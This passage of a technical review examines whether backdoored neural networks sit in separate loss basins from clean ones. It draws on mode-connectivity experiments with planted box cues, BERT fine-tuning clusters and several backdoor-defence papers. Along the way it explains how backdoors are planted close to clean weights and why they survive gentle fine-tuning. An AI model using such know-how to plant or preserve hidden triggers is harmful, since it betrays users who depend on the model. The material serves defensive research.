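The main dataset is CIFAR-10 with a box of 3 × 3 pixels added to some or all of the training images. The location of any box depends on the image's class, so aeroplanes have it in one place and frogs in another. The box appeared in 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the training images, depending on the run. Lubana and colleagues also made a version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, in which the box's colour and location together identify the class. A third dataset, Dominoes, joins each CIFAR-10 picture to a picture of a garment that indicates the CIFAR-10 class. They trained two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-18 and VGG-13.

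Four test sets reveal what a network relies on:

| Test set | What changes | Network that relies on the box | Network that ignores the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | Nothing | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Cue absent | The box is gone | Lower accuracy | High accuracy |
| Cue randomised | The box is in a random place | Mostly wrong, because it follows the box | High accuracy |
| Image randomised | The box stays, on a picture from a random class | Gives the class that the box indicates | About 10%, or chance |

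On the last test set, an answer counts as correct if it matches the class the box indicates, so a high score is bad. The randomised cue most resembles a trigger, because the box usually indicates a wrong class while the picture still shows the right one.

### A curve joins them, but a straight line doesn't

A network trained with the cue and one trained without it both have low loss on images with the box in its proper place, so it makes sense to look for a barrier between them in that loss. Lubana and colleagues tested the straight line between the two networks, the straight line after aligning them, and curves with one bend, of the kind Garipov and colleagues introduced.

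On every dataset and for both architectures, a curve connected the two networks with good performance along its whole length. Every straight line between them had a barrier, even after alignment. The barriers support the straight-line reading and, less firmly, the aligned reading, since a better permutation might exist. The curves count against the any-path reading, because they connect a network that relies on the cue to one that ignores it.

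Each curve kept the loss low only on the kind of data used to train its bend. Accuracy on the other test sets changed along the curve, as it must if the network gradually stops using the cue. Zhao and colleagues use much the same effect to repair backdoored networks. At equal clean accuracy, fine-tuning left the backdoor's accuracy 58.7% higher than their curve did.

The barrier on the aligned straight line is weaker evidence than it looks. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, discuss pairs of ordinary ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, with no cue anywhere. Each network is over 93% accurate, but even with a strong method for matching neurons, accuracy fell to 77% on the line between them. They trace much of this to the averaging itself. Matched neurons in two networks typically have a correlation of only about 0.4, and the variance of their average is

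$$\frac{1 + 0.4}{2} = 0.7$$

times that of each neuron alone. The signal shrinks again at each layer, until the last layers hardly respond to the input. When Jordan and colleagues rescaled the neurons of the mixed network to restore the original statistics, the barrier fell to 1.5%.

Lubana and colleagues also used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, among other settings. Some of the barrier between their two networks would probably exist even if both relied on the same mechanism, so the comparison would be more convincing after the same rescaling.

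### Fine-tuning away the cue

A fine-tuned network keeps the neuron order of the original network, so comparing the two avoids most of this problem. Lubana and colleagues took networks that relied on the cue, trained them for another 100 passes on images without the cue, and examined the straight line between the weights before and after this training.

At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to its starting point on images with the cue, and it still relied on the cue. At a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared on the line between the two networks, and the fine-tuned network no longer relied on the cue.

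The exception was when every training image had the box, making the cue perfectly predictive. There was then a barrier and a change in behaviour even at a small learning rate. Lubana and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned nothing about the pictures, so that it had to develop a new mechanism for images without a box.

The learning-rate result fits the hypothesis that large steps can cross a loss barrier and small steps can't, but it also fits a flat region of the loss with no barrier. Training on images without a box does little to change how the network responds to one, just as clean images never moved the trigger weight $v$ in the linear classifier. Small steps could therefore leave the cue in place even if nothing blocked them.

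Weight decay may partly explain why the large learning rate succeeded. The original training used a weight decay of 0.0001, batches of 256 and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after 40 passes and again after 80. It also used a momentum of 0.9, which carries most of each step into the next and so makes the total movement about ten times larger. If the high-rate fine-tuning used the same settings on all 50,000 images, weight decay would have shrunk an unused weight by about 58%, compared with only about 8% at a learning rate a tenth as large. The results could also fit a second explanation, that large noisy steps disrupted features the network used for both the box and the picture, and the network then rebuilt only what the new data required.

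A large learning rate could also create a barrier by itself. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) reports that the training set-up, the architecture and the dataset all affect whether two networks from the same starting point remain linearly connected. A control experiment would use the same high rate to fine-tune a network that never saw the cue, then measure the barrier. Only the amount by which the original barrier exceeds this one could reflect the change in mechanism.

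### Conjecture 1 and its converse

From these experiments, Lubana and colleagues propose (as Conjecture 1) that if no straight line of low loss joins two minimisers, even after allowing for architectural symmetries such as neuron order, the two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar, meaning that they have different invariances.

The separate-basin hypothesis depends on the converse, that different mechanisms imply a barrier. The paper's main theorem on the subject establishes this converse, although Lubana and colleagues present the theorem as confirming the conjecture in a simple case. The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, whose outputs are averaged with equal weight. The data contain several attributes that each predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity. A single threshold on a simple attribute separates the two classes, but the classes alternate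 along a complex attribute, so the network needs several thresholds to separate them.

The argument has two main steps:

1. Suppose the loss is zero all along the straight line between two networks. The output on each training example must then stay constant. Each neuron's contribution is a convex function of the position on the line, so the contributions can add up to a constant only if no neuron switches on or off along the way. Two linearly connected networks must therefore have the same neurons active on each training example.
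2. Networks that rely on attributes of different complexity need neurons that switch on for different shares of the examples. No reordering can make these patterns match, so no straight line of zero loss exists.

This result doesn't carry over to backdoors, so it doesn't support the hypothesis. The activity patterns only have to match on the data that define the loss, which for a backdoored network and a clean one are clean images. Both networks may classify those images using the same attributes and the same pattern of active neurons. The theorem would apply only if planting the backdoor had changed how the network handles clean images.

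The converse also has the exceptions mentioned earlier, for mechanisms of similar complexity. Lubana and colleagues think these hardly matter in practice, because training tends to pick up all attributes of the same complexity at once, so no two networks would differ in this way. *Flat oceans* (2026) compares pairs of networks copied from one partly trained parent and then trained on batches in different orders. It finds that loss and error can stay low along the straight line between two such networks while the outputs vary appreciably, so low loss along the line does not guarantee that the networks on it behave alike.

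The evidence for Conjecture 1 is mixed. In simulations with 512 hidden neurons, Lubana and colleagues found that networks relying on the same attribute could be linearly connected, though those relying on the complex attribute had to be aligned first. However, Ainsworth and colleagues built two tiny networks by hand that use the same information but cannot be linearly connected under any permutation. Both classify points correctly by checking whether one coordinate is negative and another is positive, but they make the two checks in opposite layers. This example does not refute the conjecture because Lubana and colleagues focus on minimisers that SGD finds.

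The ordinary ResNet-18s that still have a barrier between them after alignment are a bigger problem for the conjecture, because SGD did find those. A defender could reply that a better permutation exists, or that the two networks differ on some untested ingredient. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the conjecture very hard to refute. Nobody seems to have directly replicated the cue experiments, and a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes the claim as a conjecture.

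### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

If a barrier goes with a change of mechanism, then deliberately creating a barrier might change the mechanism. This is the idea behind connectivity-based fine-tuning, the repair method that Lubana and colleagues propose. It starts from the cue-reliant weights $w_C$ and looks for new weights $w$ that minimise a sum of three terms:

$$L_{\text{CE}}(w; D_{NC}) + L_B + \tfrac{1}{K} L_I$$

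The first is ordinary cross-entropy on $D_{NC}$, a small set of images without the cue. It keeps the network accurate on pictures.

The second, called the barrier loss, is small when there is a barrier between the new weights and the old ones:

$$L_B = \mathbb{E}_t\,\Big|\,1 - L_{\text{CE}}\big((1-t)w + t\,w_C;\; D_C\big)\Big|$$

At each step, the method picks a random point on the straight line from $w$ to $w_C$, measures the loss there on $D_C$, the original training data with the cue, and pushes that loss towards 1. Without this target, the method could raise the loss indefinitely, because cross-entropy has no upper limit.

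The third is the invariance loss. For each of the $K$ classes, it takes the average activity in the network's last hidden layer on images from $D_C$ and on images from $D_{NC}$, and penalises the squared distance between the two averages:

$$L_I = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big\| \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_C^k}\, h_w(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{NC}^k}\, h_w(x) \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_w(x)$ is the activity of that layer on image $x$, and $D_C^k$ and $D_{NC}^k$ are the images of class $k$ in each set. The barrier loss can make the network differ from the original in any way, so the invariance loss steers the difference towards ignoring the cue. Because the invariance loss compares class averages, it doesn't need the same image with and without a box.

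The table gives the test accuracies on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the original training data had the cue and 2,500 images without it were available for repair:

| Method | Cue absent | Cue present | Cue randomised | Image randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
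| Last layer first, then the whole network | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

After medium-rate fine-tuning, the network gave the class indicated by the box on 83.4% of images with a random picture. Connectivity-based fine-tuning cut this to 8.75%, about chance, and raised accuracy with a randomised box from 23.6% to 73.4%. Accuracy on images without a box fell by 1.6 points. Accuracy with the box in its proper place also fell, from 98.4% to 71.5%, as one would want from a network that no longer uses the box.

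Fine-tuning at a large learning rate also made networks stop relying on the cue, but with only 2,500 images it often left them with poor accuracy. A new network trained from scratch on those images reached 47.5% accuracy.

The method was less successful on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the training data had the cue, the repaired network still predicted the class indicated by the box on 46.0% of images with a random picture, compared with 57.9% after medium-rate fine-tuning.

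Does it work because of the barrier? Lubana and colleagues tested the method with one term missing at a time. These are the results with 70% cue data:

| Training objective | CIFAR-10, cue randomised | CIFAR-10, image randomised | CIFAR-100, cue randomised | CIFAR-100, image randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-rate fine-tuning | 27.7% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 89.8% |
| No barrier loss | 72.1% | 18.6% | 13.7% | 88.9% |
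| No invariance loss | 71.3% | 8.26% | 26% | 25.5% |
| All three terms | 72.3% | 8.60% | 34.7% | 21.2% |

The invariance loss alone achieves most of the reduction in reliance on the planted cue on CIFAR-10, but it has almost no effect alone on CIFAR-100, where the barrier loss is essential.

Even there, the network may stop relying on the cue for some reason other than the barrier. The method draws $t$ from a broad bell curve centred on the middle of the line, and about a sixth of the draws fall in the fifth of the line nearest the new network. At those points, the barrier loss is close to a direct penalty on the new network for doing too well on images with the cue. This would help explain the Dominoes result without the invariance loss. With 70% cue data, accuracy was 74.6% on images without the cue but only 28.2% on images with it, so the network seems to have learned to avoid the answer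 the cue indicates. Lubana and colleagues describe such a network as anti-correlated with the cue, and say this is an easy way to create a barrier. Testing a version that penalised only the new network's own loss on cue images, and ignored the line, would show how much the geometry contributes.

### Text classifiers that split without a planted cue

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a similar pattern in language tasks without planting a cue. For each of three tasks, they compared many fine-tuned copies of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. The copies for each task differed only in random seed, which set the order of the training data and, for two of the tasks, the starting weights of the final layer.

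One task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever the sentences share the same words. This gives the right answer for "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat was scared by the dog", but the wrong answer if the second sentence is "The dog was scared by the cat". The diagnostic set HANS contains many examples on which this shortcut fails.

For every pair of networks, Juneja and colleagues computed the convexity gap, which is the largest loss barrier on any stretch of the straight line between them. They measured it with the loss on ordinary task data and then grouped networks with small gaps between them:

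| Task | Networks | Ordinary test score, larger vs smaller cluster | Diagnostic score, larger vs smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 100 | 84.4% vs 83.9% | 30.1% vs 9.6% |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 100 | 0.879 vs 0.872 | 0.436 vs 0.424 |
| CoLA (is a sentence acceptable English?) | 48 | 0.601 vs 0.600 | 0.537 vs 0.576 |

For MNLI, the twelve networks in the smaller cluster were almost as accurate as the others on ordinary data, but much more likely to be fooled by shared words. For CoLA, the smaller cluster contained only one network, which did better than the rest on the diagnostic set.

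Juneja and colleagues also followed the QQP networks through training. Those near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted towards the larger one, while those near the smaller cluster's centre moved further into it. They conclude that the basins trap training runs. As with the box cue, loss rises along the straight line between the MNLI clusters, but they easily found curved paths where it stays nearly constant. The trapping therefore can't be due to a barrier on every path.

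This is closer to a backdoor than the box is, because the networks behave almost identically on ordinary data and differ on unusual inputs. But the result should be treated with caution for several reasons. On QQP, the clusters differ more clearly in ordinary test score than in diagnostic score, so they may partly separate better networks from worse ones. Plain distance between the weights sorts the networks about as well as the convexity gap does. When Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but had more training before fine-tuning, they found barriers about as large but no clear clusters.

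Neuron order is probably not the explanation, because Juneja and colleagues tried to align the networks and found that the existing order was already the best match. But transformers such as BERT have other symmetries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) allowed for orthogonal transformations and other invertible maps as well as permutations, and found straight lines with little or no barrier between independently trained transformers. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that large pretrained models can be linearly connected too. These symmetries may matter less for the BERT copies, which share a starting point, but the comparison would be worth repeating with the broader alignment.

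### From cues to triggers

A barrier is more likely with the box cue than with a backdoor trigger. The cue appears in most of the training images and agrees with the correct label, so the network can classify those images while learning little from the picture itself. In the poisoned dataset described earlier, only 5% of images have the trigger, which usually indicates a different class from the one pictured, and the network must still classify the other 95% in the normal way. Removing reliance on the cue can therefore mean learning much of the task again, rather than removing an extra rule as with a backdoor.

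The cue experiments suggest that the barrier depends on how much the network has learned about the pictures. Only the perfect cue, with which the network learned nothing about them, produced a barrier even at a small learning rate. A backdoored network is at the opposite extreme, because what it learned about the pictures is intact. If the pattern extends that far, its barrier should be lower, but extrapolating from experiments with box cues can't settle this.

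The losses also differ between cue and backdoor experiments. Cue-reliant and cue-free networks both do well on images with the cue and its correct label, so a barrier in the loss on those images is informative. Clean images are the only ones on which backdoored and clean networks both do well.

The failure of gentle fine-tuning does carry over to backdoors. A network can keep a rule that never applies to its new training data, and *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* finds the same with real triggers. But fine-tuning doesn't always fail. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model removed backdoors within a few passes when the user was building a classifier on top of a backdoored encoder (a network that turns images into features). It was less reliable when the user adapted a complete backdoored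 classifier to a new task.

Connectivity-based fine-tuning is hard to use against a backdoor because two of its three terms need data containing the cue. Lubana and colleagues used 47,500 images from the original training set for this. A defender with only clean images has no substitute for them, and one who had triggered images with correct labels could use true-trigger repair instead. If clean images replaced $D_C$, the method could still create a barrier in clean loss, much as other methods force the weights away from their starting point. But the invariance loss would then compare clean images with clean images, and nothing would direct the change towards the trigger. There seems to be no published test of the method on a backdoored network.

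## Measurements on backdoored networks: distance, curvature and straight paths

The box cue is not a trigger, but researchers have also studied networks with real backdoors. They have measured how far the weights of these networks lie from those of clean ones, how sharply the loss curves around them, and what happens on the straight line from a backdoored network to a repaired one. Only the straight-line measurements can reveal a barrier directly. However, the main argument for two basins from these measurements uses a quantity that has to rise along the line whether or not a barrier exists.

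### Distance from the clean weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor without starting from scratch, by taking a clean network and training it a little longer on poisoned data. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, found that this barely moves the weights. They used a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with a pattern of five pixels as the trigger and a poisoning ratio of 50%. The table gives the straight-line distance in weight space from each backdoored network to the original clean one, which had a clean accuracy of 94.72%:

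| Starting weights and data | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Distance from the clean weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network, 640 images | 97.63% | 93.58% | 1.51 |
| Clean network, all images | 99.35% | 94.79% | 2.11 |
| Random weights, all images | 99.57% | 94.74% | 44.10 |
| Random weights, all images, with a penalty on distance from the clean network | 97.89% | 94.50% | 1.45 |

So there are working backdoors within about two units of the clean weights, at almost no cost in clean accuracy.

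A short derivation suggests why. Let $w$ be the clean weights, $w + \delta$ the backdoored ones, and $r$ the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Let $g$ be the gradient of the backdoor loss at $w$, and $H$ the Hessian of the clean loss there, which is the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in each direction. At the clean minimum, the gradient of the clean loss is zero. At the backdoored minimum, the gradient of the clean loss plus $r$ times the gradient of the backdoor loss is zero. If $\delta$ is small, the first of those gradients is about $H\delta$ and the second is about $g$, so

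$$\delta \approx -r H^{-1} g.$$

Substituting this into the two losses shows that the backdoor loss falls by about $r\,g^{\top}H^{-1}g$ and the clean loss rises by about $\tfrac12 r^2 g^{\top}H^{-1}g$. The rise is therefore $r/2$ times the fall. With 2,500 poisoned images and 47,500 clean ones, $r$ is about 0.053, so the clean loss rises by about 0.026 for each unit the backdoor loss falls.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a nearby solution exists when the trigger is strong and acts in a direction where the clean loss curves very little. In a linear model, this means putting the trigger on features that hardly vary in clean data, such as a blank corner of an image or a rare word in a text. The classifier with the trigger weight $v$ is the limiting case, because its clean loss doesn't curve at all in the direction of $v$ and the backdoor therefore doesn't increase it.

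The derivation assumes that $\delta$ is small, so the evidence that real backdoored networks lie close to clean ones has to come from the measured distances. To this order of approximation, the clean loss between the two networks is a quadratic that starts at its minimum at the clean end and rises all the way to a slightly higher value at the backdoored end. The lack of a hump in between contradicts the straight-line reading for networks of this kind. A plot by Zhang and colleagues of the clean loss on a plane through weight space also shows the networks tuned from the clean one inside the clean network's basin.

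A lemma in the same paper addresses why training would find the nearby solution rather than a distant one. It combines two earlier results. According to the first, from Elad Hoffer and colleagues, the time SGD needs to reach a solution grows exponentially with its distance from the start. The second, from Zeke Xie and colleagues, gives the average time $\tau$ that SGD takes to leave a basin:

$$\log \tau = \log \tau_0 + \frac{B}{\eta}\left(\frac{C_1}{\kappa} + C_2\right)\Delta L$$

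Here $B$ is the batch size, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\kappa$ the curvature at the minimum, $\Delta L$ the height of the basin's wall, and $\tau_0$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Training reaches the close solution early and then has trouble leaving it, especially with small steps.

The lemma does not by itself support the hypothesis, because it describes a basin in the attacker's training loss. A defender minimizes the clean loss, which need not have the same barrier.

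The learning rate probably also explains some of the closeness. Zhang and colleagues tuned the clean network at a rate of 0.001, but used 0.1 for most of the run when training from random weights. The learning rate summed over all steps is 2 for tuning with 640 images, 20 for tuning with all the images, and roughly 6,000 for training from scratch, so the tuned networks had much less opportunity to move. Their distances show that backdoored solutions exist close to the clean network, but are weak evidence that training at an ordinary rate would keep the network there. The same applies to the last row of the table, because the penalty pulled the weights directly towards the clean ones.

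The network 44 units away is probably that far because of its random start rather than the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues describe it as having converged to a different minimum, but this doesn't show that the backdoor put it in a separate basin. They give no distance between two clean networks trained from different random weights, and such pairs are usually far apart too. The two clean VGG-16 networks that Garipov and colleagues connected were 50 units apart. That distance isn't directly comparable with the 44 units because the architectures differ. Differences in neuron order alone could account for much of the 44 units.

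The result hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis comes from fine-tuning these networks on 2,000 clean images. Fine-tuning completely removed the backdoor from the distant network but only partly removed it from a network close to the clean one. It did not remove the backdoor at all from a third network, which had also started from the clean weights but was penalized during poisoning for changing the clean network's outputs on clean images. If separation from clean networks protected a backdoor, the distant network should have been the hardest to repair.

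This result covers one trigger on one dataset, and the networks differ in more than distance, so it doesn't show that closeness itself makes backdoors durable. It does fit the flat-region explanation quite well, though. If a network still gives almost exactly the clean network's outputs on clean images, more training on those images can't lower its loss much, so fine-tuning should barely move its weights.

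### Curvature at the backdoored weights

A second line of work studies the curvature of the loss near a backdoored network. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) argue that backdoored networks end up in sharper minima than clean ones because they have to learn two data distributions instead of one. They measure sharpness mainly by the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

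They trained a PreActResNet-18, a variant of the usual ResNet, on CIFAR-10 with four different attacks. As clean accuracy and attack success levelled off, after about 100 passes through the data, the largest eigenvalue was much higher for all four backdoored networks than for a clean one. They also measured it before and after repair. One of the repair methods removes neurons that are especially sensitive to small adversarial changes in the weights. The other is their own method, which fine-tunes the network with a penalty on curvature:

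| Attack | Largest eigenvalue before repair | After pruning | After curvature-penalised fine-tuning | Attack success after pruning | Attack success after curvature-penalised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 573.8 | 8.42 | 2.79 | 6.87% | 1.86% |
| Blend | 715.5 | 8.65 | 2.43 | 5.77% | 0.38% |
| Trojan | 616.3 | 9.41 | 2.74 | 5.78% | 2.64% |
| Dynamic | 564.2 | 11.34 | 1.19 | 8.73% | 1.17% |

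These differences are very large, and the pruning column matters because pruning doesn't directly penalise curvature. The curvature is hard to interpret, though, because Karim and colleagues computed the loss on the training data with the correct labels, including the triggered images. With 10% poisoning, this weights clean loss to repair loss at roughly nine to one.

They reason that a poisoned dataset is anomalous because it pairs triggered images with the wrong label, so the correct labels are the proper standard for comparison. This is a sensible way to look for signs of a backdoor, but it makes the "sharp minimum" hard to interpret. Judged by the correct labels, a backdoored network misclassifies nearly every triggered image, so it isn't at a minimum of this loss. Part of the curvature of a cross-entropy loss is also proportional to the prediction error. Some of the drop in curvature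 after repair could therefore come from the network no longer giving the attacker's label, rather than from any change in the clean loss. Measuring the curvature on clean images alone would settle this.

Karim and colleagues also offer a theorem. They assume that when the weights move, the gradient of the loss changes by at most $L_c$ times the distance moved on a clean example, and by at most $L_b$ times that distance on a triggered one. They then state that $L_c < L_b$ and that $L_b$ also limits how fast the gradient of the backdoored network's overall loss can change. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian can't exceed $L_b$, and they infer that backdoored networks have sharper minima.

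The proof that $L_c < L_b$ is mostly a verbal argument. A small group of weights carries the trigger rule, so a slight change to them can switch the backdoor off. That change greatly alters the gradient on triggered images but hardly affects the gradient on clean images.

Even if this is true, it doesn't imply sharper minima. $L_b$ is only an upper limit on curvature, so a network can have low curvature even when $L_b$ is high. The limits also differ by type of data rather than by network, so $L_b$ applies to a clean network evaluated on triggered images too.

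The inference can fail badly for the linear classifier. For an image with features $x$, the limit on curvature is $\|x\|^2/4$ without the trigger and $(\|x\|^2+1)/4$ with it, so $L_c < L_b$, as the theorem states. The actual curvature of the repair loss on a triggered image is $p(1-p)(\|x\|^2+1)$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to "aeroplane". The backdoored classifier gives the triggered frog a score of 3, so $p$ is 0.95 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.045. The clean classifier gives it a score of −2, so $p$ is 0.12 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.105. The backdoored classifier therefore has less than half the curvature of the clean one on this image. The theorem can't explain the measurements on real networks, although this example doesn't refute them.

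Curvature also depends on how a network's weights are scaled. For example, suppose a single neuron $f(x) = a\,\text{relu}(wx)$ should output 1 when $x$ is 1, with loss $\tfrac12(aw-1)^2$. Any positive $a$ and $w$ whose product is 1 give zero loss and the same function, but the sharpness, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is $a^2 + w^2$. It is 2 when $a = w = 1$ and 100.01, about fifty times larger, when $w = 10$ and $a = 0.1$.

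In the same example, the two networks differ in sharpness but share a basin, because the loss is zero all along the curve $aw = 1$ that joins them. A difference in sharpness therefore doesn't show that two networks are in separate basins. Scaling is less of a worry when comparing networks trained with the same weight decay, which tends to balance the layers. It matters more when comparing a network before and after repair, because the faster version of Karim and colleagues' repair method works by rescaling parts of each layer's weight matrix.

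Smoothing helps remove a backdoor but isn't essential, which suggests that sharpness isn't what keeps the backdoor in place. In an ablation across eight attacks, the method without its curvature penalty still cut attack success to between 2.7% and 6.4%, compared with 0.1% to 2.6% with the penalty. Karim and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and adds a smoothness penalty while planting the backdoor. The attack still worked on 95.9% of triggered images at the lightest penalty and 76.0% at the heaviest, so smoothness evidently hinders backdoors somewhat but doesn't rule them out.

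None of this directly tests any of the four readings of the hypothesis, because curvature describes the loss around one network, while a barrier depends on the loss between two. If anything, the escape-time formula in the paper by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a backdoored network in a sharp minimum should be easier to dislodge than one in a flat minimum, other things being equal, because a larger $\kappa$ makes the escape time shorter.

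### The straight line to a repaired network

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* contains the most explicit claim that backdoored and repaired networks occupy separate basins. The researchers repaired each backdoored network by several methods and mixed the backdoored and repaired weights in different proportions. The main setting was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. The four attacks were a small checkerboard patch, faint noise over the whole image, a hidden pattern that differs from image to image, and an attack that leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct.

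Across the four attacks, the backdoored networks averaged a 99.09% attack success rate and 94.57% clean accuracy. True-trigger repair reduced these to 1.34% and 93.52%. The other methods, which didn't have the real trigger, also reduced attack success to a few per cent.

In the mixtures, the backdoor stayed off after true-trigger repair until more than 80% of the weight came from the backdoored network. With the other methods, attack success exceeded 20% at some mixtures with smaller backdoored shares, while the same mixtures after true-trigger repair stayed at 2% or less. True-trigger repair was also the only one of these existing methods to withstand the retuning test, and the researchers designed a new method, path-aware minimization, to imitate it.

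The researchers measured the "backdoor error", which is one minus the attack success rate, along these straight lines. It rises steeply from each backdoored network to its repaired version, and they call this rise an error barrier. It stays high all the way from the network repaired with the true trigger to each of the other repaired networks. They conclude that the repaired networks share one basin and the backdoored network is in another.

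But backdoor error, like backdoor loss, has to rise between a backdoored network and a repaired one. It goes from about 0.01 to about 0.99, so the standard formula gives a "barrier" of about 0.49 for any successful repair, however the error changes in between.

The variant that subtracts a sloping line instead of the plain average doesn't support the conclusion either. It would give a large value for true-trigger repair, but only because the error rises early, nearly reaching its maximum a fifth of the way along the path, and then levels off at 100%. A barrier between two basins requires low error at both ends, and here the error is low only at the backdoored end.

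In the linear classifier, backdoor error on the triggered frog jumps from 0 to 1 as $v$ falls past 2. The paper's criterion would therefore put the backdoored and clean versions in different basins, even though nothing separates them in clean loss.

The 80% result can be interpreted simply using the same classifier. If a repair pushes $v$ past zero to −10, the line from the backdoored weights to the repaired ones runs from 5 to −10 and crosses $v = 2$ a fifth of the way along. The backdoor would therefore stay off until the backdoored network made up 80% of the mix. If the repair stopped at $v = 0$, the backdoor would return at 40%. The landscape is the same in both cases, and the repairs differ only in how far past the switching point they went.

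The difference between true-trigger repair and the other methods is real and probably useful, since it goes along with resistance to retuning. It reflects a margin of safety along one straight path, which can exist without a loss barrier on that path.

The flat line of high backdoor error between repaired networks also needs careful interpretation, because a ruined network would have high backdoor error too. We also need to know the clean error before concluding that two networks share a basin.

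*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* does report clean error along the lines between backdoored and repaired networks, in an appendix. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, it reports "almost no clean error barrier" for a range of repair methods. The networks along these lines still classify clean images well as the backdoor stops working. This is the measurement that matters for the hypothesis, and it goes against the main text's conclusion.

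That comes close to directly demonstrating the no-barrier reading for these pairs, and it contradicts the straight-line reading. It falls slightly short because the appendix plots error rather than loss. A network can become less confident without changing its answers, so error can stay level while the loss rises somewhat.

### Beyond the fine-tuned weights

If the ground is this flat, why doesn't ordinary fine-tuning cross it? *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* examines the straight line from a backdoored network to its fine-tuned version and then continues the line beyond it:

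$$w_t = w_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,(w_{\text{fine-tuned}} - w_{\text{backdoored}}), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2$$

At $t = 0$ this is the backdoored network, at $t = 1$ it is the fine-tuned one, and at $t = 2$ it is a network twice as far from the backdoored one in the same direction. The researchers did this for four attacks on a PreActResNet-18. They fine-tuned on all the available clean images so that a shortage of data couldn't explain a failure.

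For three of the attacks, clean loss fell steadily from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ while backdoor loss stayed low, so fine-tuning slightly improved the network on its ordinary task but left the backdoor intact. BadNets was the exception. Beyond $t = 1$, backdoor loss rose substantially and attack success dropped, with little harm to clean loss.

The paper defines the "backdoor region" as the set of weights within some distance of the backdoored network whose backdoor loss is below a threshold. The region ends where the trigger stops working well, regardless of clean loss. The definition doesn't require a barrier at that edge, although the paper's description of networks as trapped in the region suggests one.

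The linear classifier behaves in much the same way. In the earlier calculation, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning shrank $v$ from 5 to 3.03, and the trigger still worked. Carrying on for the same distance again gives $v = 1.06$:

| $t$ | $v$ | Clean loss | Backdoor loss | Label with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.05 | aeroplane |
| 1 | 3.03 | 0.13 | 0.30 | aeroplane |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.13 | 1.27 | not aeroplane |

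The backdoor survives fine-tuning and disappears a little further along the same line, although the clean loss never changes. In the real networks, however, the clean loss fell during fine-tuning, so something other than the backdoor was moving them.

The paper explains the growth in backdoor loss with a second-order approximation. If the backdoored network is at a minimum of the backdoor loss, the loss should grow with the square of the distance in any direction where it curves upward:

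$$L_{\text{backdoor}}(w_t) - L_{\text{backdoor}}(w_0) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\, d^{\top} H_{\text{b}}\, d$$

Here $d$ is the step from the backdoored to the fine-tuned weights, and $H_{\text{b}}$ is the Hessian of the backdoor loss. Doubling the length of $d$ quadruples the rise in backdoor loss. The assumption is only approximately right, since the attacker minimised a mixture of clean and backdoor loss, and the approximation is less reliable further out. More importantly, it describes only the backdoor loss, so it doesn't guarantee that clean loss stays low in the same direction. Experiments have found that it does, and distance-driven detoxification, which pushes the weights away from their starting point, depends on this.

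These extended lines are evidence for the no-barrier reading that doesn't rely on a repair method. Each starts at a backdoored network and continues until attack success falls, with clean loss low the whole way. They also explain why two papers describe such similar lines so differently. The line in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* ends at a network chosen because its backdoor is off, so backdoor loss must be high there. The line in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* reaches a fine-tuned network whose backdoor is usually still on, so backdoor loss is low up to that point. Clean loss or clean error stays low on both lines.

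### Backdoored networks and independent clean ones

Every flat line described so far joins networks that share a training history and most of their neuron order, which makes a low-loss line more likely. A defender might also reasonably object that a repaired network isn't truly clean, especially since retuning brings its backdoor back so quickly. The original hypothesis is about networks that never had a backdoor.

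None of the measurements above compares a backdoored network with a clean one under the controls described earlier. The closest is a plot by Zhang and colleagues, which places a backdoored network trained from scratch in a different basin from the clean one but doesn't include a pair of clean networks for comparison.

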